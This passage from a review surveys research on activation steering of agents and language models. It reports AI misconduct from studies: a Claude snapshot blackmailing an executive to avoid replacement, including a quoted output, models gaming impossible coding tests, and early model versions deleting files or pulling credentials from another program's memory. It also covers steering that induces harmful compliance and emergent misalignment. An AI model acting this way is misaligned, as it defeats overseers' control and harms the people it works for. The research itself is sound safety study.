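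Edits to the plan can also help the agent. In another 200 levels, the tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time to compute before moving. When Bush and colleagues added either the first step into the corridor or a push that moved the box aside to its plan, the agent could solve such levels without the extra time. The success rate depended on which layer they edited. They also varied the strength of the vectors in the levels with two routes, and vectors that were too weak or too strong worked less well.

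Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan of a similar network without probes. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, and other channels do the same for the agent. They edited these channels to make the network take a different action from the one it was about to take, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves:

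| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the path of the agent | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for the agent | 20.7% |

The channels for the agent's path scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. A high score here means less than in Bush and colleagues' experiments because it counts a single changed action rather than a completed level. The channels for the next action score highest, but editing them changes the agent's next move without changing its goal.

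Another test shows how much the agent depends on its stored plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

They also traced how the network forms its plan. Its weights start path segments at the boxes and at the targets, extend them from both ends until they meet, and cut them back where they hit a wall. The activations hold the resulting route, but the tendency to connect boxes with targets is built into the weights. Editing the channels that represent the targets' locations might send a box to the wrong square, much as editing channel 55 redirects the mouse. But the network learned only one kind of task, so its weights may not contain a second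 goal that an edit could activate.

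## Steering which task a model chooses

Unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, a language model can write a story, solve an equation or help with a fraud, and an experimenter can ask it to choose between such tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's open model Gemma-3-27B that predicts these choices, and steering along it can reverse them.

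### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete. They randomised the order so that a tendency to pick the first task would not favour any particular task.

Each choice shows only which of two tasks won. To give every task a number, they fitted a utility $\mu$, using a model in which a task's appeal varies around its average from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is then

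$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of a task's appeal and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose the square root equals 1, and a story has utility 2, an equation 1 and a spreadsheet 0. The model should then choose the story over the equation 84% of the time, the equation over the spreadsheet 84% of the time, and the story over the spreadsheet 98% of the time. If its choices went in circles, no set of utilities would fit them.

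Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the softmax has the same form as a standard model economists use to fit utilities to human choices, so the difference between two options' token scores can be read as a difference in utility. They estimated attitudes to risk in twelve models and found all of them risk-averse, to varying degrees. But the models' preferences changed with the prompt and broke the rule that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. A fitted utility therefore summarises choices under particular prompts and may not predict choices under others.

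### A vector that reverses choices

Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations $x$ at the token that ends the user's message:

$$\hat\mu = w^\top x + b$$

They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. On new tasks, predicted utilities correlated with fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

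A probe could predict the model's choices by recognising the kinds of task it usually chooses. To check, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences with instructions such as "you adore cheese". For tasks about the subject of the instruction, changes in the probe's score had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The probe therefore detects something about how the model currently rates a task, as well as what the task is.

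The weights $w$ form the preference vector. Emotion vectors can also shift a model's stated preferences, but this one comes directly from choices. To steer with it, Gilg and colleagues added it at layer 23 to every token of one task's description, $A$, and subtracted it from every token of the other's, $B$:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + c\,n\,\hat w \;\text{ for } t \in A, \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t - c\,n\,\hat w \;\text{ for } t \in B$$

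Here $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one, $n$ is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and $c$ is the steering strength. As $c$ went from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability of choosing task $A$ rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The two figures describe the same result, because steering against one task means steering towards the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

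The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, described only a weak effect of steering, which suggests that the details of the intervention matter a lot.

Steering a single task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one task could make the model avoid it every time, but adding the vector helped only a little. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because most harmless tasks already score close to the maximum. When at least one task was harmful, adding and subtracting the vector worked about equally well.

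Two further results limit what we can conclude about how models choose. When the researchers removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same, while removing a random direction changed more of them. Gemma can evidently choose without the vector, even though adding it overrides the choice. The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering barely worked in Qwen. The swing in probability was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but it clearly failed to reproduce the main result in a larger model of a different design.

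### Good by the current persona's lights

If the vector contained the assistant's goals, adding it should make any persona choose more as the assistant would. Gilg and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma prompts for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. Although the vector was trained only on the default assistant's choices, it steered all six. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95.

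When the researchers added the vector to a harmless task's description, the evil persona chose that task. This suggests that the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If it did, the persona should have moved towards harmful tasks whichever task they steered.

The probe's scores also depended on the persona. Gilg and colleagues showed the model responses that carried out either harmful requests or harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless responses scored 4.52 points higher on average under the assistant persona, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model still gave the harmless responses higher scores, based on the same words.

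The direction therefore seems to represent something like "good by the current persona's standards". This would explain the results when the researchers steered open-ended answers instead of choices between two tasks. Under the evil persona, moderate steering raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.1 to 4.9. Under the assistant persona, the rating stayed at 1.0, the bottom of the scale. The same steering made the evil persona comply with 95% of harmful requests, up from none, and the assistant with 45%. The effect therefore depends on the persona, but the vector is not safe to use on the assistant either.

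That dependence counts against the idea that the vector carries a fixed goal. The vector strengthens the model's preference for whatever the experimenter applies it to, and the rest of its effect depends on the persona. The direction itself may also differ between personas. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, a probe trained on the assistant persona failed to predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the standard model partly carried over to all eleven fine-tuned characters they tested.

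### When the outcome is not on offer

The Gemma result passes the test of choice because the tasks exclude each other and the vector can make a persona choose a task it would normally avoid. The result also holds for varied tasks and under several prompted personas. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model would look for a new route, because both tasks are already in the prompt and the experimenter marks one of them.

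The agent with one hall and two events would probably book the wedding if its prompt listed "book the wedding" and "book the conference" and the vector were added to the first phrase. If the hall then cancelled, the useful next step would be to ask about a marquee, but the prompt doesn't mention one, so there are no tokens to add the vector to. An experimenter could wait for the agent to think of marquees and then apply the vector to that idea, but the experimenter would then be doing the planning.

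Some evidence suggests that steering acts on the options as listed. Gilg and colleagues copied activations at the end of the user's message from one run into another. This reversed the choice about 84% of the time when the two runs had the same tasks in opposite orders, and about 31% of the time when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones. Part of what the model stores at that point is therefore "the second option", whatever that option is. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of choices involving pain and pleasure, found that steering strength had a correlation of 0.94 with how the model divided its probability between two numbered answers, but only 0.20 with the steered answer's probability among all possible tokens. Steering mostly moved probability from one listed answer to the other.

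In one experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business requests rather than a list of options. Some requests contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering the tokens that described the problem stopped the model from mentioning it. When they subtracted the vector from the corresponding harmless detail in an innocent version, the model invented an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage. Changing how the model rates a described fact can therefore change what it does about that fact, even when no one names the action.

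To test for goals, an experimenter could steer only a sentence stating an outcome, such as "the couple gets married on the 14th", and then ask the agent to choose between emailing a marquee company and emailing the conference speakers. Neither option would mention the wedding. If the agent chose the marquee company, and asked about gardens once every marquee was taken, the value placed on the outcome would have extended to the means of achieving it. That would be much stronger evidence of a steered goal than a choice between two labelled tasks.

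Another test would measure effort. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that forcefully instructing models to do well improves their persuasive essays and grant abstracts, but not their scores on standard reasoning and coding benchmarks. Researchers can therefore use these writing tasks to detect extra effort. If steering made a model value an outcome, the model might write a better abstract when promised that outcome for doing so.

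### Programming languages and libraries

A programmer who asks for a function often doesn't specify a language, so the model has to choose one without being given a list of options. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered choices of language and library in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. They used five pairs: Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, NumPy and CuPy, Matplotlib and Seaborn, and the C++ libraries STL and Boost.

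For each pair, they computed the average difference in activations between prompts that asked for one side and prompts that asked for the other, as CAA does, and added it to the activations at every token in one layer. They had 162 programming problems for Python and C++. For each of the other pairs, they had 100 prompts asking for one side, 100 asking for the other, and 100 neutral prompts. They chose the layer using half of the prompts and tested the result on the other half. Another language model judged which programming language or library each answer used.

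Without steering, the models nearly always chose common options such as Python and NumPy. The vectors shifted all three models towards the intended option, and in CodeGemma-7B they often gave almost complete control. Steering towards common options was easier than steering towards rare ones such as Boost and CuPy. Steering could often override a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite option, though less reliably when the target was rare. At higher steering strengths, the code became repetitive or incomplete.

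These vectors change a real decision, even when the prompt doesn't list the options. But a program's language is an attribute, and a library is usually a means to an end. The judge also didn't check whether the code worked. One could test whether a model had the goal of using CuPy by running it as an agent on a machine where CuPy is missing. An agent with that goal would try to install the library, while one with only a habit of writing its name might stop at the error or switch to NumPy.

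### Attitudes to risk

Willingness to take risks should affect many different decisions, so it is a good test of whether steering carries over to new situations. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens of currency for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A player indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble once the prize passed 100 tokens. The model switched at about 125.

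The researchers trained a probe to distinguish runs in which the model gambled from those in which it played safe, then steered along the probe's direction. By adjusting the steering strength, they could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2. Prompts were much harder to calibrate. Telling the model to be "barely" risky had no effect, while "slightly" risky moved the switching point to between 20 and 25. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also found that when a model chose between a stock fund and US Treasuries, steering changed its risk aversion more smoothly than prompting did.

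This precise control may come from changing the model's belief about the gamble rather than its attitude to risk. In the runs that trained the probe, the prize varied and the model gambled when the prize was large, so the probe may have learned to recognise a large prize. Adding its direction would then make the model act as though the prize were bigger.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors carry over. They steered four models in two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, where going further can earn more but risks a loss. They also gave the steered models two personality questionnaires. The table shows the typical effect of each kind of vector, divided by the spread of the effects of random vectors. Values below 3.5 are hard to distinguish from chance.

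| Source of the vector | Effect on play | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own decisions in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (general), 33.4 (about risk) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of a daring person made the models describe themselves as daring but did not change how they played. This is a serious problem for any claim about goals that relies on a steered model's statements, including the answers about correction and shutdown in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result in Gemma-2-9B, where an ordinary contrastive vector had little effect on risky choices, but vectors fitted to the model's behaviour could increase or decrease them.

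Vectors from the models' own decisions had by far the largest effect on play, but they kept only 7% of that effect in the other game. A general taste for risk should have carried over better, so, like the lottery probe, these vectors may represent something about the game, such as a favourable set of cards. The vectors from instructions affected both play and answers, but their effect on play fell to 32% after Kocielnik and colleagues removed simpler cues, such as a tendency to pick larger quantities. By combining two vectors, the researchers could also make a model report one attitude and act on the opposite one.

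### Generosity and patience

Steering for generosity transferred to other tasks better than steering for risk. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to divide $100 with a stranger. They compared its activations under prompts calling it "generous" with those under prompts calling it "selfish", and used a sparse autoencoder to build a vector from the features that differed. They then applied the vector to other games under neutral prompts. In one, the model could send money to a partner, who received three times the amount and might return some. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

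The transfer is real, but the games are similar, since each asks for one whole number, usually an amount out of $100. In one game, the model stated the smallest offer it would accept from another player, and adding the vector raised that amount. A more generous player would have no reason to demand more, so the vector may represent fairness, or simply an even split. Zhang and colleagues found that the vector barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, which rules out a general push towards larger numbers. But the puzzles have correct answers, so a push towards the middle would affect them less than it would affect a free choice of amount.

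In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found a similar effect with Qwen 2.5-7B. An altruism vector raised the average gift to a stranger from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. With a forgiveness vector, stronger steering made the model sound more forgiving towards a partner who had betrayed it, but it sent that partner less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious sum of around $30.

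In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B more patient by steering it towards long-term options. At the best layer, steering multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by 3.4, which would turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Slightly stronger steering damaged the text. The unsteered model also had trouble choosing options that would meet a deadline. When it had a deadline of one to five years and could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, it chose the larger sum 47 to 53% of the time, depending largely on the order of the options, even though only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Making such a model more patient doesn't make it better at choosing what will serve a plan.

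Most of these experiments end after one answer. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) also includes a simulated job search, in which the model receives offers and decides whether to accept one or keep looking. In simple games about dividing money, steering reliably moved models towards keeping more for themselves. It was less consistent in the job search, where the value of refusing an offer depends on what might come later. Even without steering, some of the models' choices there didn't fit any stable preference.

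## Steering emotions and character traits to change conduct

Most of those experiments had the model choose between acceptable options. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also steered models in situations that give them an incentive to blackmail or cheat. These experiments bear more directly on goals, because blackmail is usually a means to an end. If a vector makes a model blackmail more often, it may have changed the model's goal, or only the means the model will use to pursue it.

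### Vectors from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 stories in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the vector is

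$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary most.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. When the researchers varied only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose approached dangerous levels. The activation depends on the current passage, so in a story it follows the emotions of whichever character matters at that point. The researchers found no lasting mood of the assistant in it.

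### Preferences between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

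The emotion vectors predicted these scores. As the model read about an activity, the activation of "blissful" correlated with the activity's score at r = 0.71, and that of "hostile" at r = −0.74. The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, adding each to the tokens that described half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the more positively a vector's activation had correlated with the scores, the more steering with it tended to raise them (r = 0.85).

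On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the chance of choosing an activity from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it from 50% to 15%. These shifts are large between activities of similar appeal, but too small to reverse the strongest preferences. If defrauding the elderly gained 212 points, the model would still choose formatting tables over it about 97% of the time. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, which they fitted directly to choices, had a larger effect in Gemma. Sonnet also only stated its preferences here and did not carry out the activities it chose.

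### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes one of the staged scenarios used to test conduct. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, though the released model rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. The model wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL" in one response with "calm" subtracted.

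Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed hesitation. Adding a moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer use it to threaten the executive. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that strengthening an emotion did not steadily increase its effect on behaviour.

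In the coding test, no honest solution can meet the requirements. One task is to write a function that sums a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, which passed the tests but would not work in general. Without any steering in this run, the activation of "desperate" rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. In the steering experiments, adding "desperate" increased such cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it.

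The two ways of increasing cheating produced different text. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. In those cases, the vector changed the model's conduct without making its text sound desperate, and a classifier for emotional tone would have found nothing unusual.

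### Ends or means

A simple model of choice shows why the rates alone can't settle what the vector changed. Suppose the model scores each action $a$ by

$$U(a) = w\,P(\text{tests pass} \mid a) - \lambda\,c(a)$$

where $w$ is the importance of passing, $c(a)$ is how objectionable the action is, and $\lambda$ is how much the objection counts. With invented numbers, cheating passes the tests 90% of the time and has $c = 1$, while honestly reporting failure scores 0:

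| What the vector changes | $w$ | $\lambda$ | Score for cheating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | Report failure |
| Importance of passing | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | Cheat |
| Weight of the objection | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Cheat |

The model does not acquire a new goal in either case. A coding model steered toward desperation still has the goal of passing the tests, and the steering either strengthens that goal or weakens the model's aversion to cheating. If the goal is stronger, the model should also make more honest attempts to write a faster function. If the aversion is weaker, the model should also take shortcuts in tasks where little is at stake.

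The argument that steering changes the model's goal starts from what the user wanted, which was a function that adds up lists. The tests were there to check it, so a model that set out to write a working function and settles for passing the tests has changed its goal. But the unsteered model did the same in the example above, so the vector only made an existing tendency more common. Blackmail was also an existing tendency, since the snapshot chose it in more than a fifth of runs with no vector. Strong anger is a better candidate for a changed goal, because exposing the affair punishes the executive but does little to stop the replacement. But the anger could also have made the model less competent, so that it still aims to survive but no longer plans well enough to use its leverage.

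*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the study's findings with what emotions do in living things, and concludes that the model's representations change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do. This supports the view that the model's goals stay the same.

Experiments on a later model separate ends from means more clearly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published assessment of the model, describes early versions that sometimes took destructive steps without authorisation, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut real coding sessions off just before such a step and steered the model as it continued. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect,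 as did those for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". The user's task was the same each time, but the vectors changed whether the model stopped to consider the risks.

This also complicates the result from Sonnet, where calm reduced misconduct. If calm gave a model better goals, it should reduce misconduct in both settings. More likely, calm reduces misconduct that comes from panic and increases misconduct that comes from carelessness, though the two models may also just differ.

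One session comes close to the test of new routes. The user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The signing credentials were missing, so the model tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. The researchers steered with a sparse-autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code". When they subtracted it, the model stopped considering a search of the other program's memory and pursued the same goal by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the searching, but because the model more often called the task unsafe and declined it. There is no sign that it adopted another goal when it gave up this one.

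### Persona vectors

A character trait should affect conduct in many more situations than a passing emotion, so steering a trait might be a better way to influence a model's goals. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced vectors for such traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Starting from a description of a trait, researchers prompt a model to give answers that express the trait and answers that oppose it, then subtract one set's average activations from the other's, as in CAA. CAA takes its activations from a single answer letter, whereas a persona vector averages over all the tokens of each answer. A judge model scores the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait.

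Some trait descriptions include a goal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines "evil" as "actively seeking to harm or manipulate humans", while "sycophantic" means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. But a high score for evil shows only that the answers sound evil, and a model's scores can change more than its behaviour does. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model had cost another player $100 and could offer compensation. Steering it towards altruism tripled the judge's rating but raised the sum offered by only half.

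Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed vectors for 53 traits in two models. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and the vector raised it by at least 10 points:

| Kind of trait | Traits | Steerable in Qwen3-8B | Average gain | Steerable in gpt-oss-20b | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as sarcastic | 19 | 16 | 21.4 | 7 | 11.3 |
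| Clinician's manner, such as empathy | 17 | 10 | 18.4 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Teacher's manner, such as patience | 8 | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Agentic, such as goal-oriented | 9 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

The last row is weaker evidence against steering goals than it looks. Both models already scored at least 70 on all nine agentic traits, which left limited room for improvement, and Zeng and colleagues added the vectors but never subtracted them. Also, how goal-oriented an agent is depends on how firmly it pursues its goal, whatever the goal is.

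The method requires evil answers from the model to build a vector for the "evil" trait, but gpt-oss-20b refused to write them. A vector from a fine-tuned variant brought out the trait in the original model, although the original's written reasoning still contained some refusals.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, steering with a vector for one trait could make the model enact a different character who has that trait, along with that character's other traits and goals.

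### Misalignment that spreads

Researchers first saw this kind of spread in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews evidence that persona vectors are the mechanism behind emergent misalignment, since adding them induces it and subtracting them suppresses it.

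Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, produced a similar effect without changing the weights of the model they steered. They fine-tuned a copy of it on insecure code, then gave the original and the copy the same 6,000 coding requests. Their vector is the copy's average activation minus the original's. They multiplied it by 3 and added it to a few middle layers of the original while it read a new request and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. The table shows how often each model gave a coherent, harmful answer to 313 requests for help with things such as disinformation and illegal goods:

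| Model | Original | Copy fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In Gemma and Llama, the fine-tuned copies were no more harmful than the originals on this test, but the vectors computed from them had a clear effect. Multiplying a difference by three may amplify an effect too weak to show in the copy's own answers. In a separate series on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where nearly all the answers were incoherent.

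A vector from a copy fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful answers, so steering alone doesn't cause the effect. But the secure-code copy itself gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests, so some of the harmful answers from the copies fine-tuned on insecure code may come from fine-tuning on code in general.

*Where is the Mind?* also predicts that steering should fail if applied too late in the network, because persona vectors would work by opening paths through later layers. Cao and colleagues' comparison of layers fits this prediction. Adding the vector at layers 22 to 25 of Qwen3.5-27B led to harmful answers 33.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% at layers 24 and 25 alone, though the latter also meant steering half as many layers. In the main experiment, the same four layers and strength produced harmful answers only 23.3% of the time, so small differences between vectors and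 fine-tuning in the table may mean little.

The effect is broad, but it does not clearly change the model's goals. The test measures whether a model carries out a harmful request, and a model that does so may still be aiming to do what the user asks, with less weight on the objection (a smaller $\lambda$ in the formula above). By contrast, Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models could still refuse harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. The closest equivalent for steering is Dunefsky and Cohan's 2025 finding that vectors for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Korznikov and colleagues, who built their vectors differently, saw only limited spread from one subject to another.

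Steering a model toward one good trait can also improve its other behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model lowered that rate and made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original on a separate test.

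### Coupled behaviours

If traits travel together because one character has them both, researchers should be able to create such a link by inventing a character. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, did this with three characters. For each one, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents describing two of the character's behaviours. After this training the model showed almost no sign of either. They then steered it with a persona vector for the first behaviour and measured the second:

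| Steered behaviour | Second behaviour | Highest rate of the second | With overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 70% | 60% |

The same steering produced none of the second behaviours in a model that had not been trained on the documents. These rates are the highest found in a search over layers and steering strengths, which used only ten questions for each behaviour. The second behaviour appeared in only a limited range of those settings.

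Vectors for related traits overlap, and *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering towards "nervous" also raised "careless", by 18% as much. To test whether such overlap explains the link between the two behaviours, Hahm and colleagues subtracted from the first behaviour's vector its component along the second's. This made little difference (last column), which suggests that the link lies mainly in how later layers respond to the vector.

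A model can also combine links it learned separately. In a fine-tuning experiment, some documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Further training on the rubber-duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had described the style and whisky together.

In the documents about the character with an interest in quantum mechanics, quantum computing is a means to conquest, so steering a model towards that interest also brought out the aim of conquest. Unlike the desperate coder, this model stated an aim that it had never expressed without the vector. But it did so only in answers to questions and had no opportunity to act on the aim. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors for a daring person changed only what models said about themselves, and the same may be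 true of a vector for a would-be conqueror.

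## Steering agents that act over many steps

The wedding agent might send thirty messages before it books a hall. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and can't repair a mistake, it completes all thirty steps 55% of the time. If a steering vector lowers the success rate for each step to 95%, the agent completes all thirty only 21% of the time. A side effect too small to notice in a single answer can therefore make a long task much more likely to fail.

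### The same push on every token

At each step an agent reads what has happened, writes reasoning that can exceed a thousand tokens, and then writes an action. All of this text stays in its context and is reread at every later token, which can strengthen or weaken a vector's effect. If steering leads the wedding agent to write "a marquee might do", that sentence keeps influencing the agent even after steering stops. But if the agent writes "the user asked for the conference", that sentence counteracts the vector from then on.

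Researchers have tried gentler operations than adding the same amount everywhere. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies one of three operations at every reasoning token. Let $v$ be a direction of length one and $p = v^\top h$ the extent to which a token's activation $h$ already points along it:

$$\text{addition: } p' = p + s \qquad \text{cap: } p' = \min(p, \tau) \qquad \text{floor: } p' = \max(p, \tau)$$

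With $s = 2$ and $\tau = 3$, three tokens would change as follows:

| Before | Addition | Cap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

A cap removes an excess and leaves other tokens unchanged, while a floor adds what is missing. All three methods still push in one direction, regardless of what the situation requires.

### What an agent's activations reveal

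Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in mazes that ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of ten grids for every combination of size and wall density. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Difficulty therefore affected the model's behaviour, as did the useless key described earlier.

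The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a small nonlinear network identified 75.7% of the squares, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but recovered the walls poorly. The gap suggests that steering vectors may work poorly here, because they make linear edits. If no single direction represents the goal's position, adding one vector probably won't change that representation.

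On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on that map. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a different goal, although a map that is off by a square or two will also make some mistakes look correct by chance.

Another probe predicted the agent's planned moves from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations just after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before it. For longer plans, the activations before the reasoning worked better. From these, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. By the time the agent is about to act, its activations mostly contain information about the next move, so an edit at that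 point has little of the longer plan to change.

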